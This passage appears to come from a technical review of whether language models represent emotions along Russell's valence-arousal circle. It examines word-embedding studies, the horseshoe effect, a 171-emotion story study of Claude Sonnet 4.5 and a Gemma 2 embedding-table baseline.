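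The closest test examines only the order of the emotions around the circle. Belaref, Sadok and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect*, averaged the vectors that text and speech models produced for each of Russell's eight categories. They then searched all 5,040 ways of arranging the categories around a circle for the one whose neighbouring categories had the most similar vectors. With text and speech combined, the best arrangement matched Russell's exactly. Because every arrangement ties with its mirror image, chance would produce this match about once in 2,520 tries.

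Belaref and colleagues used human valence and arousal ratings to sort recordings into the eight categories, then trained the combined model to classify emotions, so some of the circle was already in the labels. The correct order doesn't establish circular symmetry either, since emotions arranged in an ellipse could have the same order.

### Why happy and sad end up close together

The eight-word table gives opposite emotions a similarity of −1. Real word vectors rarely do, because opposites share many contexts. In *Distributional Models of Word Meaning*, Lenci (2018) describes the assumption behind these methods, that a word's contexts do much to characterise its meaning. But "happy" and "sad" both fit "a ___ ending" and "a ___ song", and people often mention them together. Such contexts indicate that the two words concern the same subject, but not that they are opposites.

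Contexts that suit every emotion word, such as "I feel ___", do little harm, since subtracting the average vector removes their effect. Contexts that a word shares only with its opposite are the problem. Suppose these add a to each word's similarity with its opposite. They also add a to its similarity with itself, because a word shares all its contexts with itself. The circle's two eigenvalues stay at 4, but three new components appear, each with an eigenvalue of 2a.

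When a is 1.5, opposites have a cosine of .2, so they are more alike than emotions at right angles, whose cosine is 0. The first two components still form the circle, though they account for only 8/17, or 47 percent, of the variance. Once a passes 2, where the cosine between opposites is .33, the new components account for more variance than the circle's components do. A word has the same position as its opposite along each new component, so a plot of the first two components would put "happy" and "sad" at the same point.

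This example is still symmetric, because similarity still depends only on distance. But similarity no longer falls steadily as distance grows, so the wave that goes around the circle once no longer has to come first.

Real embeddings show some of this mixing, as in the RoBERTa group that contained both "excitement" and "sadness". In *Emotion topology* (Plisiecki and Sobieszek, 2024), the top words at the pleasant end of a component calculated from Reddit comments include "hate" alongside "love" and "fun". *Disentangling Latent Emotions of Word Embeddings on Complex Emotional Narratives* (2019) reports that emotions overlap in raw GloVe vectors and separate better after a network has learned to predict valence ratings from them. A language model's activations on a whole story should show less of this mixing, because a story about a funeral has few of the contexts that "happy" and "sad" share.

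### Valence without much arousal

A circle needs two dimensions, but static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, have mostly supplied only one. In *The principals of meaning*, Hollis and Westbury (2016) analysed word2vec vectors trained on Google News for 12,344 words with human ratings. They labelled a principal component (PC) with a property only if each was the other's best match. PC1 matched word frequency, PC2 concreteness, PC5 valence (r = .50) and PC7 dominance, or how much in control a word makes people feel (r = .38). No component qualified as arousal, because the closest, PC2, correlated more strongly with concreteness (r = .64) than with arousal (r = .27).

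Arousal ratings are noisier than valence ratings. Hollis and Westbury note that agreement between two halves of the raters was only .69 for arousal, compared with .91 for valence. The usual correction for noise divides a correlation by the square root of this agreement. It raises the correlation for arousal from .27 to .33 and the one for valence from .50 to .52, so most of the gap between them remains.

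These results don't transfer directly to lists of emotion words, because most of the 12,344 words have little to do with emotion. The pleasant end of PC5 has "picturesque" and "splendid", and the unpleasant end has "harmful" and several anatomical terms. The list also includes words like "rotor" and "mango", so arousal (how agitated a feeling is) can hardly be a leading source of variation. A study using only emotion words could find arousal in a much earlier component.

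Smaller sets of words have given mixed results. *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) mapped the word2vec similarities among words used in a study of emotional word processing. The map's second dimension matched valence almost perfectly, but arousal did not appear. Plisiecki and Sobieszek instead combined all the Reddit comments that readers had labelled with the same emotion and used Doc2Vec, an extension of word2vec, to learn one vector for each collection. Their second component looks like arousal, with surprise, anger and excitement at one end and sadness, grief and relief at the other. But when they placed 364 single words along it, the correlation with arousal norms was −.13, which has the wrong sign and which they report as not significant.

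Static vectors contain information about arousal, but it is spread across many dimensions. The GloVe regression in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* used 18 dimensions to predict valence and 80 to predict arousal, and still predicted arousal less well. The calm end of its arousal direction includes "shelf", "drawer" and "meadow", so the direction partly separates violent events from furniture and countryside. Gemma 2's embedding table has a similar imbalance between valence and arousal.

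*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* finds this imbalance even in the layers of a language model when the input is a single word. Positions along its valence axis correlated with human ratings at up to .71, and those along its arousal axis at up to .23. The paper explains the gap by arguing that arousal depends on the situation, which a word alone doesn't provide. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the human raters also saw only single words and still agreed with each other far better than .23.

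### How a single line can look like a curve

Even if word counts supply valence and little else, a plot of emotion words will usually show a curve rather than a straight line. Statisticians call this the arch effect or horseshoe effect. It occurs when items lie along one ordered dimension and their similarity levels off with distance. The first component then runs from one end to the other, and the second separates both ends from the middle. Karkada and colleagues prove this for words on an open line with exponentially falling scores. The components are again waves. The first makes about half a cycle along the line and the second about a full one, so plotting them together gives a horseshoe.

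A small invented example shows how misleading this can be. Five words are ordered only by valence, and similarity halves with each step, so neighbours have a similarity of .5, words two steps apart .25, and so on. The table shows the words' positions on the first two components and the arousal ratings people might plausibly give them.

| Word | PC1 | PC2 | Invented arousal rating |
|---|---|---|---|
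| miserable | −.62 | .43 | 3 |
| sad | −.48 | −.15 | 2 |
| indifferent | 0 | −.56 | 1 |
| glad | .48 | −.15 | 2 |
| delighted | .62 | .43 | 3 |

PC1 accounts for 44 percent of the variance and PC2 for 26 percent. PC2 correlates with the arousal ratings at .99, although the similarities were not based on arousal. A researcher who relied on correlations with human norms would report a valence axis and an excellent arousal axis.

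The five words also form a V with the neutral word at the bottom, much like the layout that Choi and Weber found in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. They asked each model to choose an emotion for each Reddit comment. The models agreed with the human labels for only 14 to 21 percent of the comments, and Choi and Weber calculated the distances between emotions from those matching comments alone.

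Choi and Weber attribute the V to the link between intense valence and high arousal. They take this link from research on people and did not measure it separately inside the models. The arch effect is another possible explanation. In that case, the models represent mainly valence, and the analysis bends that one dimension into a curve.

Their method makes an arch fairly likely because it uses probe accuracy as the distance, and accuracy can't exceed 1. In Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy was above .9 in every layer, so very different pairs had little room to be further apart than moderately different ones. Similar layouts appeared with cosine distances, so the ceiling on accuracy can't be the whole explanation, although cosine distances can level off too.

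Choi and Weber also applied Isomap, a method that measures distance along a curve instead of straight across it. When they used it to reduce the data to one dimension, it preserved which emotions were neighbours better than a linear reduction did. The emotions ran smoothly from unpleasant to pleasant, as they would if the V were a bent valence line. However, Isomap gave the same result on human ratings of valence and arousal. The arch effect can't explain the curve in those ratings, because people rated arousal directly and it wasn't derived from similarities. Emotion words do therefore follow a curve in human judgement, and the models may have reproduced it accurately.

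Both explanations fit the comparison with human norms. The models' layouts matched the human ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. But a bent valence line would also match human ratings that form a V. Recordings of electrical brain activity from 123 people watching emotional videos also produced a V, but they add little evidence because Choi and Weber again measured distance by the accuracy of pairwise classifiers.

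Emotions with similar valence but different arousal could help distinguish an arch made from valence alone from a real arousal dimension. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so an arch would put them in nearly the same place, while an arousal dimension would separate them. The second component in Plisiecki and Sobieszek does separate them, so it looks more like arousal than an arch. Calm and excitement would make a similar test on the pleasant side, but the Reddit comments have no label for calm, boredom or sleepiness. Without the lower half of Russell's circle, the data could show little more than a V.

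### What a circle costs a classifier

In *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) trained models to arrange emotions in a ring. They added a layer to several existing models and trained it on texts with up to 12 emotion labels. One training objective pushed different emotions as far apart as possible, and another made the cosine between two emotions match the angle between them on a circumplex.

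The second objective produced a clear ring but made the emotions harder to tell apart. On a 0-to-1 measure of how well k-means clusters recovered the labels, the average score over four datasets fell from .76 to .72 for the text-embedding model mE5 and from .73 to .58 for Llama-3.2-3B. The ring did about as well as the alternative when there were few labels, but worse by comparison as the number grew. Twelve emotions evenly spaced on a ring are only 30 degrees from their neighbours, whereas in a space with hundreds of dimensions they can all be about 90 degrees apart.

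Training a model only to distinguish emotions would therefore be unlikely to produce a ring. If a ring appears in a model trained to predict text, it more likely comes from the relations among emotions in that text than from any advantage in telling the emotions apart.

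## The 171-emotion study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its controls

Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to predict text before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant. Its emotion geometry could therefore come from how that text relates emotions to each other, or from the stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used to measure it. They took several precautions in their study, published in April 2026, but nearly all of these concern the stories rather than the text the model learned from.

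### From emotion words to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words. Many, such as "afraid", "angry" and "happy", would appear on almost any list of emotions, but others, such as "stubborn", "greedy" and "sleepy", are closer to character traits or bodily states. The researchers combined every word with each of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence or a tenant receiving an eviction notice.

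Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination, or 205,200 in all. The researchers told it which emotion the main character should feel but prohibited it from using that word or any direct synonym. Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions, about one in 700, to check that the intended emotion came across.

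They then calculated a difference of means for each emotion from Claude's activations on the stories, starting at the 50th token, as Hollowell later did with Gemma. Finally, they found the principal components of Claude's activations on dialogues in which a person asks an AI assistant for help and neither shows any emotion. They removed enough of these components from every emotion vector to account for half the variance in the dialogue activations. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

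### The geometry

PC1 runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and PC2 from serene or reflective states to angry or playful ones. The figure labels give their shares of variance as 27 and 14 percent, but one caption gives 26 and 15. Hollowell noticed the discrepancy and used the labels. Either way, the two components explain 41 percent of the variance, far less than they would if the emotions formed a flat circle.

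To interpret the axes, Sofroniew and colleagues used ratings of 151 terms by 300 people, which Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. Only 45 of the 171 emotions have such ratings. Across those 45, PC1 correlated with pleasantness at .81 and PC2 with arousal at .66. With so few emotions, the 95 percent intervals are wide, about .68 to .89 for pleasantness and .45 to .80 for arousal. Arousal also matched a single component less closely than valence did, because in some layers it was spread over PC2 and PC3.

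The unpleasant end of PC1 is fear rather than sadness, so the axis might be tilted towards arousal. A list with too few words for some combination of valence and arousal could cause this, but Claude's own ratings of all 171 words suggest the list has no such gap. Those ratings correlated strongly with human ratings where both existed (.92 for valence and .90 for arousal), and valence and arousal were uncorrelated across the whole list (−.02).

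The vectors for opposite emotions such as joy and sadness had negative cosines. Some pairs had to have negative cosines, because subtracting the overall average makes the 171 vectors add up to zero, but which pairs had them is informative.

K-means clustering with k = 10 gave families of 2 to 41 words. The largest, which Claude named "Fear and Overwhelm", includes "terrified" and "worried", but also "amazed", "puzzled" and "disgusted". Basic-emotion theories usually treat disgust as its own family. It was unlikely to form one here because "disgusted" is the only word of its kind on the list, while fear has "afraid", "scared", "frightened", "terrified" and several more. A list with six words for revulsion might well have produced a disgust family.

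Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the geometry surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might give a similar result. They present the geometry as a sanity check on their vectors, not as evidence against the word-statistics hypothesis.

### The same topics with different events

Every emotion was paired with every topic, so a story's topic doesn't reveal its emotion. If Claude had chosen its own topics, the sad stories would probably have had more funerals and the joyful ones more weddings. Suppose the eviction topic raises some activation by 6 and the fence topic raises it by 2. Each emotion has equally many stories on both topics, so together they raise every emotion's average over those stories by 4, and subtracting the overall average removes this effect.

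But stories on the same topic can still contain different events, because Claude has to invent a reason for the character to feel the emotion. The paper's appendix has 60 stories, five for each of twelve emotions, and two of them seem to share the topic of an employee training a replacement. In the story about fear, the narrator prints the wrong training materials and can barely meet the newcomer's eyes. In the story about guilt, the employee once falsified paperwork to hide an accident that nearly killed a contractor. If every guilt story had a hidden wrong like this and it raised some activation by 3, subtracting the average across all 171 emotions would remove only 3/171, or about .02, and leave the rest in the guilt vector.

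Perhaps it should stay, since having done something wrong is part of what guilt means. This reason applies less to details that come from the genre, such as a concealed crime, which is a convenient way to explain guilt in one paragraph. Most people's guilt is presumably about smaller things.

The topics also limit which versions of an emotion can appear. In about half of them, someone discovers, finds or learns something, and hardly any put a character in physical danger. In the published fear stories, the threat comes from things like a meeting invitation, a letter hidden in a second-hand novel and a folder of old schoolwork. Stories about fires and car crashes might give a different fear vector. Crossing emotions with topics can't show whether they would, because all 171 emotions share the same 100 topics.

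Starting the average at the 50th token leaves out the opening of each story, where the emotion may not yet be apparent. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which applied a similar method to 23 emotions in a Llama model, also started at the 50th token, but to reduce the influence of tokens that reflect the prompt's format. Neither reason concerns the vocabulary in the rest of the story.

### What the word ban leaves in the stories

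Banning the emotion word removes the most obvious clue. Hollowell generated new stories with the same instructions and found no violations in a sample of 300, but checked only for the word itself and its obvious variants. Synonyms are harder to keep out. In the original study's published stories, a happy character's laugh is "surprised and delighted" and a calm character's posture is "relaxed", and both "delighted" and "relaxed" are on the list of 171 emotions.

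The instructions also encouraged Claude to describe bodies, and it often did so in stock phrases. Four characters in the 60 published stories wipe their hands on their jeans, and all four are desperate, nervous or guilty. Jaws go slack in two of the five stories about surprise. Chests feel hollow in two of the sad stories, tight in stories about fear and guilt, and warm in a happy one. They also expand with pride and inspiration. Sofroniew and colleagues asked for varied phrasing, but Claude could vary it only among the stories it was writing at the time, so a phrase could easily recur in stories on the next topic.

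These descriptions alone could produce a good part of the geometry. Racing hearts and sweaty palms go with activated emotions and steady breathing with calm ones, so a system that detected only such phrases might find something like an arousal axis. Descriptions of warm or hollow chests could similarly help separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Shaking hands would be less useful, because they appear in the published stories for eight of the twelve emotions, including love and inspiration.

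It is hard to measure how much these phrases contributed, because Sofroniew and colleagues released neither their code nor the full set of stories. But Hollowell used a similar set and recovered much of the geometry, though not the arousal axis, from the embedding table alone. Evidently, the words that the ban leaves in the stories still carry considerable emotional information.

### The model as writer and reader

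The emotion word is missing from the stories, but it appeared twice in the instructions, once to specify what the character feels and once to ban it from the story. Each story therefore reflects what Claude associates with a particular word. If "heartbroken" and "grief-stricken" occur in similar contexts in the training text, Claude will probably write similar stories for them, and similar stories will give similar vectors. So word statistics can affect the geometry even if neither word appears in any story. Starting from events and then asking people which emotion each one conveys would avoid this problem.

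Claude wrote the stories and was also the model whose activations were measured. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted text that reflects what Claude connects with each emotion. This suits their main purpose of studying how these representations affect Claude's behaviour, but it makes the geometry partly circular. If Claude treats nostalgia as a kind of grief, it will put losses into its nostalgia stories, and its activations on those stories will then be similar to its activations on stories about grief. "Nostalgic" did end up in the same family as "grief-stricken" and "heartbroken". Many people would probably place it closer to "sentimental", which is in a family of pleasant emotions.

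Giving the stories to a different model removes part of this circularity. Hollowell did this with Gemma and found a broadly similar arrangement of emotions, but Claude had still written the stories.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) also varied which model wrote the stories. Two small models each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and each model then read both sets. According to Hollowell, the correlation between the models' arousal axis and human ratings peaked at .17 to .21 on one set and at .41 to .45 on the other. The models and the emotion words were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the stories.

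### What the neutral dialogues can remove

Sofroniew and colleagues added the last step of their method because they found that things unrelated to emotion sometimes activated the vectors. The neutral dialogues cover programming, factual questions and practical advice. The directions along which these dialogues vary most presumably reflect differences such as code versus prose, so removing them should do little harm.

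The step can't remove a confound that the dialogues don't contain. They have no pounding hearts or family secrets, so the directions that represent such things are unlikely to be among the dialogues' leading components. The main findings were much the same without this step.

### Tests on other kinds of text

The vocabulary hypothesis is easier to test on text unlike the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve messages to Claude, each meant to suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years, and in another, someone is breaking into the user's apartment. Just before Claude's reply, the vector for the intended emotion was generally strongly active, so the vectors are not tied to the style of short fiction.

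The messages still contain emotional language. The one about love includes "grateful", which is on the list of 171, the one about guilt ends with "I feel terrible", and the angry user wants to scream. The "loving" vector also responded to all twelve messages, which the researchers link to Claude's tendency to reply with empathy. A measurement taken at that point therefore mixes the user's emotion with the tone of the coming reply. In a related test, the researchers changed only a number, such as the dose of a drug.

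When a user reported not feeling an emotion, the matching vector was active at the emotion word in early layers, but its activation fell almost to zero in later ones. In another experiment, users described the same anniversary party in the same words after saying that their marriage had been going either really well or really badly. In late layers, the "happy" vector's activation during the description differed depending on what the user had said about the marriage. These results rule out the possibility that the vectors react only to each word as it appears, but they could still be reacting to a combination of words, including "not" or "hard" earlier in the message.

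The vectors also make Claude more likely to produce words that were banned from the corresponding stories, such as "anger" and "rage" for the "angry" vector and "guilt" and "conscience" for the "guilty" vector. A tally of the words in the stories could not produce this result, so Claude evidently connects the scenes with the missing words. But it could have learned that connection from text in which smashed coffee mugs appear near the word "anger", so the result is equally compatible with the word-statistics hypothesis.

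Sofroniew and colleagues also checked whether the vectors contain the plots of the stories. They added vectors to Claude's activations while it answered "What just happened?" Claude mostly replied that it had no context, and it did not mention plot details such as evictions or lost rings. This is a fairly weak test, because averaging over 100 topics should already have removed any particular plot. It also can't detect whether the vectors encode stock details that recur across topics, such as sweaty palms.

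### Dialogues instead of stories

The researchers repeated the extraction with generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant. They assigned the two speakers' emotions at random, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. Vectors for the current speaker's emotion behaved much like the story vectors. Across about 6,300 transcripts, the activations of the two sets correlated at .65 on average. On the twelve test messages, agreement was good for most emotions but much lower for calm and love.

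The researchers also made vectors for the emotion of the speaker who was not talking. These were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the current speaker, but the pattern of similarities among them was much the same. The words in the current speaker's turn don't explain this well, since they mostly express a different, randomly chosen emotion. However, attention could have carried over information from the other speaker's earlier words.

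The dialogues only partly test the stimulus hypothesis. They show that the arrangement does not depend on short fiction, but they used the same 171 emotions and 100 topics, with the emotion word again banned. A different list could still give different axes.

A probe that works on the kind of text used to train it may fail on other text. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character does not express it. On new examples of the same kind of generated text, it chose correctly among 15 emotions 71 to 83 percent of the time in four kinds of scenario and 39 percent in a fifth, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content, and they suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated text. The passages in ordinary documents that most activated the story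 vectors did illustrate the right emotions.

Even so, Sofroniew and colleagues think that confounds in the stories probably still affect the vectors to some extent. They also warn that the vectors may be "biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion", a limitation that Hollowell accepts for the Gemma study too. Such a bias could also affect the geometry. Real anger is sometimes quiet, but a writer who has one paragraph and can't name the emotion has good reason to choose its most typical signs. This would make the emotions easier to tell apart, so the axes and families may look clearer in Claude's stories than they would in people's diaries.

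## Emotion structure in the token embeddings of Gemma 2

Claude's stories convey emotions partly through stock phrases, so even a method that uses only which words occur should recover some of the geometry. To measure how much, Hollowell built emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B's embedding table, without running any of the model's layers.

### How the baseline works

The baseline uses the same 205,200 stories and the same averaging and subtraction as the vectors from Gemma's layers, but it uses each token's entry in the embedding table instead of its activation. The cleaning step removes the main directions along which the neutral dialogues' averaged embeddings vary. Hollowell, in *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, the page for the released data, calls the result a "bag-of-embeddings null". It shows what the method would find if the layers contributed nothing.

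Averaging ignores word order, so "the dog chased the boy" and "the boy chased the dog" have the same average. It also makes each emotion vector a weighted sum of embedding-table entries. A token's weight is its share of the tokens in that emotion's stories minus its average share across all the emotions. Suppose "trembling" is a single token that makes up 6 in every 1,000 tokens of the fear stories and an average of 1 in every 1,000 across all the emotions. Its entry then gets a weight of 0.005 in the fear vector. The baseline therefore depends on both the words Claude used for each emotion and how the embedding table arranges them.

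Claude's word choices could produce structure among the emotion vectors even if the arrangement of the token embeddings meant nothing. If each token embedding were a random vector of the same length, two of them would typically have a cosine of only about .015 in 4,608 dimensions, so two emotion vectors would be similar only if their stories overused the same tokens. For instance, if fear stories have 5 extra uses of "trembling" and 3 of "sweat" per 1,000 tokens, and nervous stories have 4 of each, the cosine between the two emotion vectors is 32/(√34 × √32), or about .97, regardless of what the two words mean.

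In the real baseline, the cosine similarity is .960 between "afraid" and "scared" and .916 between "joyful" and "happy". At layer 31, the values are .987 and .977. High similarity between near-synonyms may therefore reflect little more than the similar stories Claude wrote for them. Shuffling the embedding table's entries among the tokens and rebuilding the vectors would be a useful control, because it would keep Claude's word choices but destroy the table's arrangement.

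### What the embedding table has in common with layer 31

Hollowell treats layer 31, two thirds of the way through the network, as the main layer for Gemma 2 27B. The figures below compare it with the embedding table and with averages over bands of layers. "Agreement" is the match between two sets of pairwise similarities among the 171 emotions. The arousal figures for layers 0 to 26 use the absolute value of each layer's correlation, since the sign changes from layer to layer.

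| | Agreement with layer 31 | PC1 with valence ratings | PC2 with arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | .882 | .479 | .179 |
| Layers 0–11 | .887 | .465 | .229 |
| Layers 12–21 | .898 | .476 | .245 |
| Layers 22–26 | .978 | .685 | .272 |
| Layers 27–34 | .999 | .735 | .646 |
| Layer 31 | 1 | .720 | .668 |

With a correlation of .48, human valence ratings account for 23 percent of the variation along the embedding table's PC1, compared with 52 percent at layer 31. Only 45 emotions have ratings, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is wide, about .22 to .68. The embedding-table vectors evidently reflect valence to some extent, but the correlation can't separate the effect of Claude's word choices from that of the meanings stored in the entries.

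Arousal ratings account for 3 percent of the variation along PC2 in the embedding table and 45 percent at layer 31. Hollowell concludes that the network has to create the arousal information itself. This goes a little further than the evidence, because a low correlation with PC2 does not mean that the vectors lack information about arousal. Up to layer 26, PC1 or PC3 matched arousal best. GloVe vectors also contain this information, but it is spread over many dimensions. Gemma's layers may create the arousal information, or they may gather scattered information into one leading component.

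A few large components can produce most of the .88 agreement. Hollowell later reported a participation ratio of 8.39 for the layer-31 vectors. This ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared variance shares, so the squared shares add up to .119. PC1 contributes .267², or .071, and PC2 contributes .134², or .018. If similarity is measured by dot products, which simplifies the arithmetic, PC1 alone would agree with the complete vectors at √(.071/.119), or .77. Deleting only PC2 would leave an agreement of √(.101/.119), or .92. Hollowell used cosines, so the exact values would differ, but an agreement of .88 is clearly compatible with having no arousal axis.

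The variance shares are an even weaker guide to whether PC2 follows arousal. PC1 and PC2 account for 23.1 and 14.5 percent of the variance in the embedding-table vectors, and for 26.7 and 13.4 percent at layer 31. These shares are nearly the same, but PC2 follows arousal in only one of the two sets of vectors.

Hollowell sorted the embedding-table vectors into ten emotion families and compared them with a reference grouping at layer 31. The adjusted Rand index was .48, but even at layer 31, groupings from different random starts agree with the reference at only .62 on average. The broad families therefore seem to be largely in place before any layer runs, though the groupings are too unstable to show much about any particular boundary. The reference grouping matches the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at .55, so replacing layer 31 with the embedding table changes the families only slightly more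 than replacing Gemma with Claude.

The emotion structure changes little over the first 22 layers. Agreement with layer 31 rises only from .88 to .90, and the valence correlation stays the same as in the embedding table. Both rise sharply between layers 22 and 26, and the arousal axis settles from layer 27 onward.

Hollowell measured how strongly the emotion vectors at each layer favoured their own emotion words in Gemma's output vocabulary, and this too changed at about the same depth. In the 27B models, the median emotion word ranked no better than chance after the first layer and did not enter the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens until layer 23. Hollowell has not tested whether ordinary words become readable at the same point, so this might reflect a general change in how the middle layers relate to the output vocabulary. Still, the layers seem to do more than pass along the geometry of the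 embedding table.

### Six models and the cleaning step

Hollowell repeated the baseline on six Gemma 2 models, a base version and an instruction-tuned version at each of three sizes (about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters). "Raw" vectors have not gone through the cleaning step. The "layer" columns give the cleaned result about two thirds of the way through each network.

| Model | Valence, raw embeddings | Valence, cleaned embeddings | Valence, layer | Arousal, raw embeddings | Arousal, cleaned embeddings | Arousal, layer |
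|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | .030 | .485 | .711 | .195 | .125 | .499 |
| 2B tuned | .029 | .485 | .764 | .193 | .128 | .363 |
| 9B base | .063 | .507 | .715 | .315 | .150 | .577 |
| 9B tuned | .074 | .500 | .777 | .325 | .174 | .554 |
| 27B base | .378 | .479 | .720 | .282 | .179 | .668 |
| 27B tuned | .380 | .479 | .772 | .288 | .178 | .578 |

After cleaning, all six models have valence correlations between .48 and .51 and arousal correlations between .12 and .18. None of the arousal correlations is statistically significant. The layers raise the valence correlations by .21 to .29 and the arousal correlations by .24 to .49. The arousal gain depends partly on which layer is read. In the 2B base model, the arousal correlation rises from .50 at layer 17 to .66 at layer 18.

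Without cleaning, valence is close to zero in the four smaller models. Cleaning removes three directions that account for half the variance of the neutral dialogues' embeddings. Hollowell suspects these directions reflect generic properties such as word frequency, text length and formatting, but did not measure what they contain.

Such a direction could hide valence. For example, if the emotion vectors have a variance of 4 along formality and 1 along valence, and the two are unrelated, PC1 is formality and its correlation with valence is 0. Removing formality makes valence the new PC1, although the information about valence has not changed. The near-zero raw correlations therefore show only that valence is not the leading axis in those models' uncleaned vectors, and it could still be present along another axis.

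Cleaning uses no human ratings, so it has no built-in bias towards a valence axis. It also lowers the arousal correlation in all six models, so it probably doesn't simply inflate any match with human judgement. However, the valence result depends on cleaning in four of the six models, though not in the 27B models. The reason for this difference is unknown. Size may not be the cause, because the models also differ in training. Google trained the 27B models from scratch but trained the smaller ones to imitate a larger model.

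The imbalance also appears with other human ratings. Across five sets of ratings, the embedding table's correlations range from .44 to .54 for valence and from .00 to .22 for arousal. In the two largest sets, which cover 161 and 126 of the emotions, the arousal correlation is below .10 in every model. These two sets are better evidence than the original 45 ratings that the embedding table's PC2 is not an arousal axis.

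But the six models are far from independent confirmations. They share a tokenizer and a training lineage, and they all received the same stories, so each token has the same weight in every model's baseline. This shared weighting also affects another of Hollowell's results. A rotation and a change of scale, fitted on about 137 emotions, were enough to map one model's embedding-table vectors onto another's, and every left-out emotion landed closest to its counterpart for all 30 ordered pairs of models. Embedding tables with random entries could probably do well on this test too, because the shared word counts would arrange the emotions in much the same way in both models' tables.

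### How far word counts go without an embedding table

Hollowell also tested word counts directly, by matching each emotion's counts on half of the story topics with the counts on the other half. Each half has 600 stories per emotion. The closest match was the right emotion for 150 of the 171 emotions (87.7 percent) in one direction and 151 (88.3 percent) in the other, compared with about one expected from guessing.

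Gemma's own vectors did only slightly better on the same topic split. Maps from one model to another found the right emotion 87 to 92 percent of the time, and maps between the two halves of a single model's data did so 88 to 92 percent. Successful matching across topics is therefore not evidence that a model's emotion vectors capture more than vocabulary.

Deleting the single-word emotion names left these scores unchanged, which is not very surprising, since Claude was told not to name the emotion it was writing about. But when a text has no emotion words, its other words may not always identify the emotion. In the scenes of *AIPsy-Affect*, a dictionary of emotion-related words did not distinguish the eight intended emotions, though a dictionary is a weaker test than a count of every word.

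The word-count result is limited because it pools 600 stories at a time, so very small differences in vocabulary can add up to a reliable signature that no single story has. It also tests only whether word counts can recognise an emotion, which is different from placing it correctly among the others. Word counts could match grief with grief on every topic and still put it next to joy. Comparing the principal components of the word counts with human ratings would test the geometry more directly.

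Pooling many words also explains an apparent conflict with another study. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes to distinguish six emotions and a neutral class in Reddit-style posts, using only the last token of each post. Accuracy was 14 percent, the same as guessing, on that token's embedding-table entry, and 72 and 78 percent halfway through the two models they tested. The last token is presumably often a punctuation mark or a fixed end marker, whose entry is the same after a sad post as after a cheerful one, whereas Hollowell's average includes the entries of all the later words in a story.

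A comparison on text written by people gave a more moderate result than the one on Claude's stories. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) used short descriptions of situations from ten emotion categories and tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A classifier that used only weighted word counts chose the right category 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.6 percent for a probe on the model's best layer and 10 percent for guessing. Word counts therefore achieved 83 percent of the probe's improvement over chance.

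The probes' accuracy rose from the embedding table through the early layers and peaked at layer 11 of 28, so the layers added usable information. Some of the descriptions contain emotion words such as "scared" and "thankful", which makes the task easier for both the word counts and the probes.

### Do the vectors peak on their own emotion words?

Hollowell tested whether the emotion vectors at layer 31 merely detect the emotions' names, in which case each vector should respond most strongly to its own emotion's name. The test used 47,274 documents from public text collections, including conversations with chatbots. For each of the 171 vectors, Hollowell took the 20 documents with the strongest activation, 3,420 cases in all. The emotion's own word appeared in the document in only 148 cases, and the strongest activation fell on that word in 9 of those (6.1 percent).

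This is good evidence against a simple name detector, but 6.1 percent is much higher than chance. The documents behind these cases average about 1,150 tokens. If the peak were equally likely to fall on any token, a word that appeared once would receive it less than 0.1 percent of the time. The observed rate is about 70 times what chance predicts for a word that appears once, 35 times if the word typically appears twice, and 23 times if it appears three times. Emotion words do seem to make a peak more likely, though the peak usually falls on another token.

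A peak elsewhere in the document doesn't rule out an influence from the word either. Attention carries information forward, so "afraid" can raise the activation at a later token. For about half of the vectors, the strongest token in the whole collection was a numeral, punctuation mark, blank or function word such as "the". Many of the numerals belong to placeholders for people's names, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". Gemma processes text from left to right, so "overjoyed" can't have caused the activation at the name before it, but earlier words could have. The placeholders may also produce peaks for reasons unrelated to emotion. Random directions peaked on these four types of token even more often than the emotion vectors did (66 percent versus 52 percent).

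The test also provides little evidence about emotional vocabulary other than the emotion's name. Claude mostly avoided the name when writing the stories, so it had little chance to shape the vectors, but descriptions of racing hearts and shaking hands had plenty. The fear vectors do seem to reflect such descriptions. Hollowell examined the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors and found that the 320 peaks fell in only 72 distinct places. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell compares the group to a single detector of racing hearts, which is close to what the vocabulary hypothesis predicts.

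### From "present in the embedding table" to "merely lexical"

The baseline has no access to word order or to the relations between characters, so it can't represent who hurt whom. Any structure in it must come from the words used and their entries in the embedding table. This supports only part of the claim that the valence axis is merely lexical, meaning that it comes from individual words and not from any understanding of the events in a story.

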